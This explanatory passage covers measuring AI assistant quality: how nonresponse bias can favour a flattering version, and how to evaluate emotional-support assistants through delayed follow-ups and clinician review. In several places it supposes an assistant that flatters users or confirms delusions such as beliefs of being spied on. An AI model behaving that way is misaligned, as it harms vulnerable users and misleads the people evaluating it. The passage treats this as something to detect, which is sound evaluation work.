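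Missing replies can make the worse version of an assistant look better in a follow-up. Suppose 70 per cent of people do well with version A, and 60 per cent with version B, which is more flattering. Of those who do well, 40 per cent answer the follow-up in both groups. Of those who do badly, 20 per cent of version A's users answer, but only 10 per cent of version B's users do, because they blame themselves. Among those who answer, 82 per cent did well with version A and 86 per cent with version B. Using official records or paying people to answer would reduce this problem.

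Emotional support is different because feeling better is part of the result. Users are the best judges of whether they feel less alone, but not of whether their suspicions are true, such as a belief that the neighbours are spying on them. The developer should ask users a week or a month after a conversation how they are, whether they stand by what they did after it, and whether they are seeing other people as much as before. With the users' consent, a clinician should also read some of the conversations to look for false beliefs that the assistant encouraged.

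If users report feeling better but the clinician finds that the assistant is confirming delusions, the developer should not discount the finding because of those reports. The developer also should not randomly assign people in a crisis to a version that might be worse. Testers following scripts can stand in for people in a crisis, but they can show only what the assistant would say, not whether it would help.
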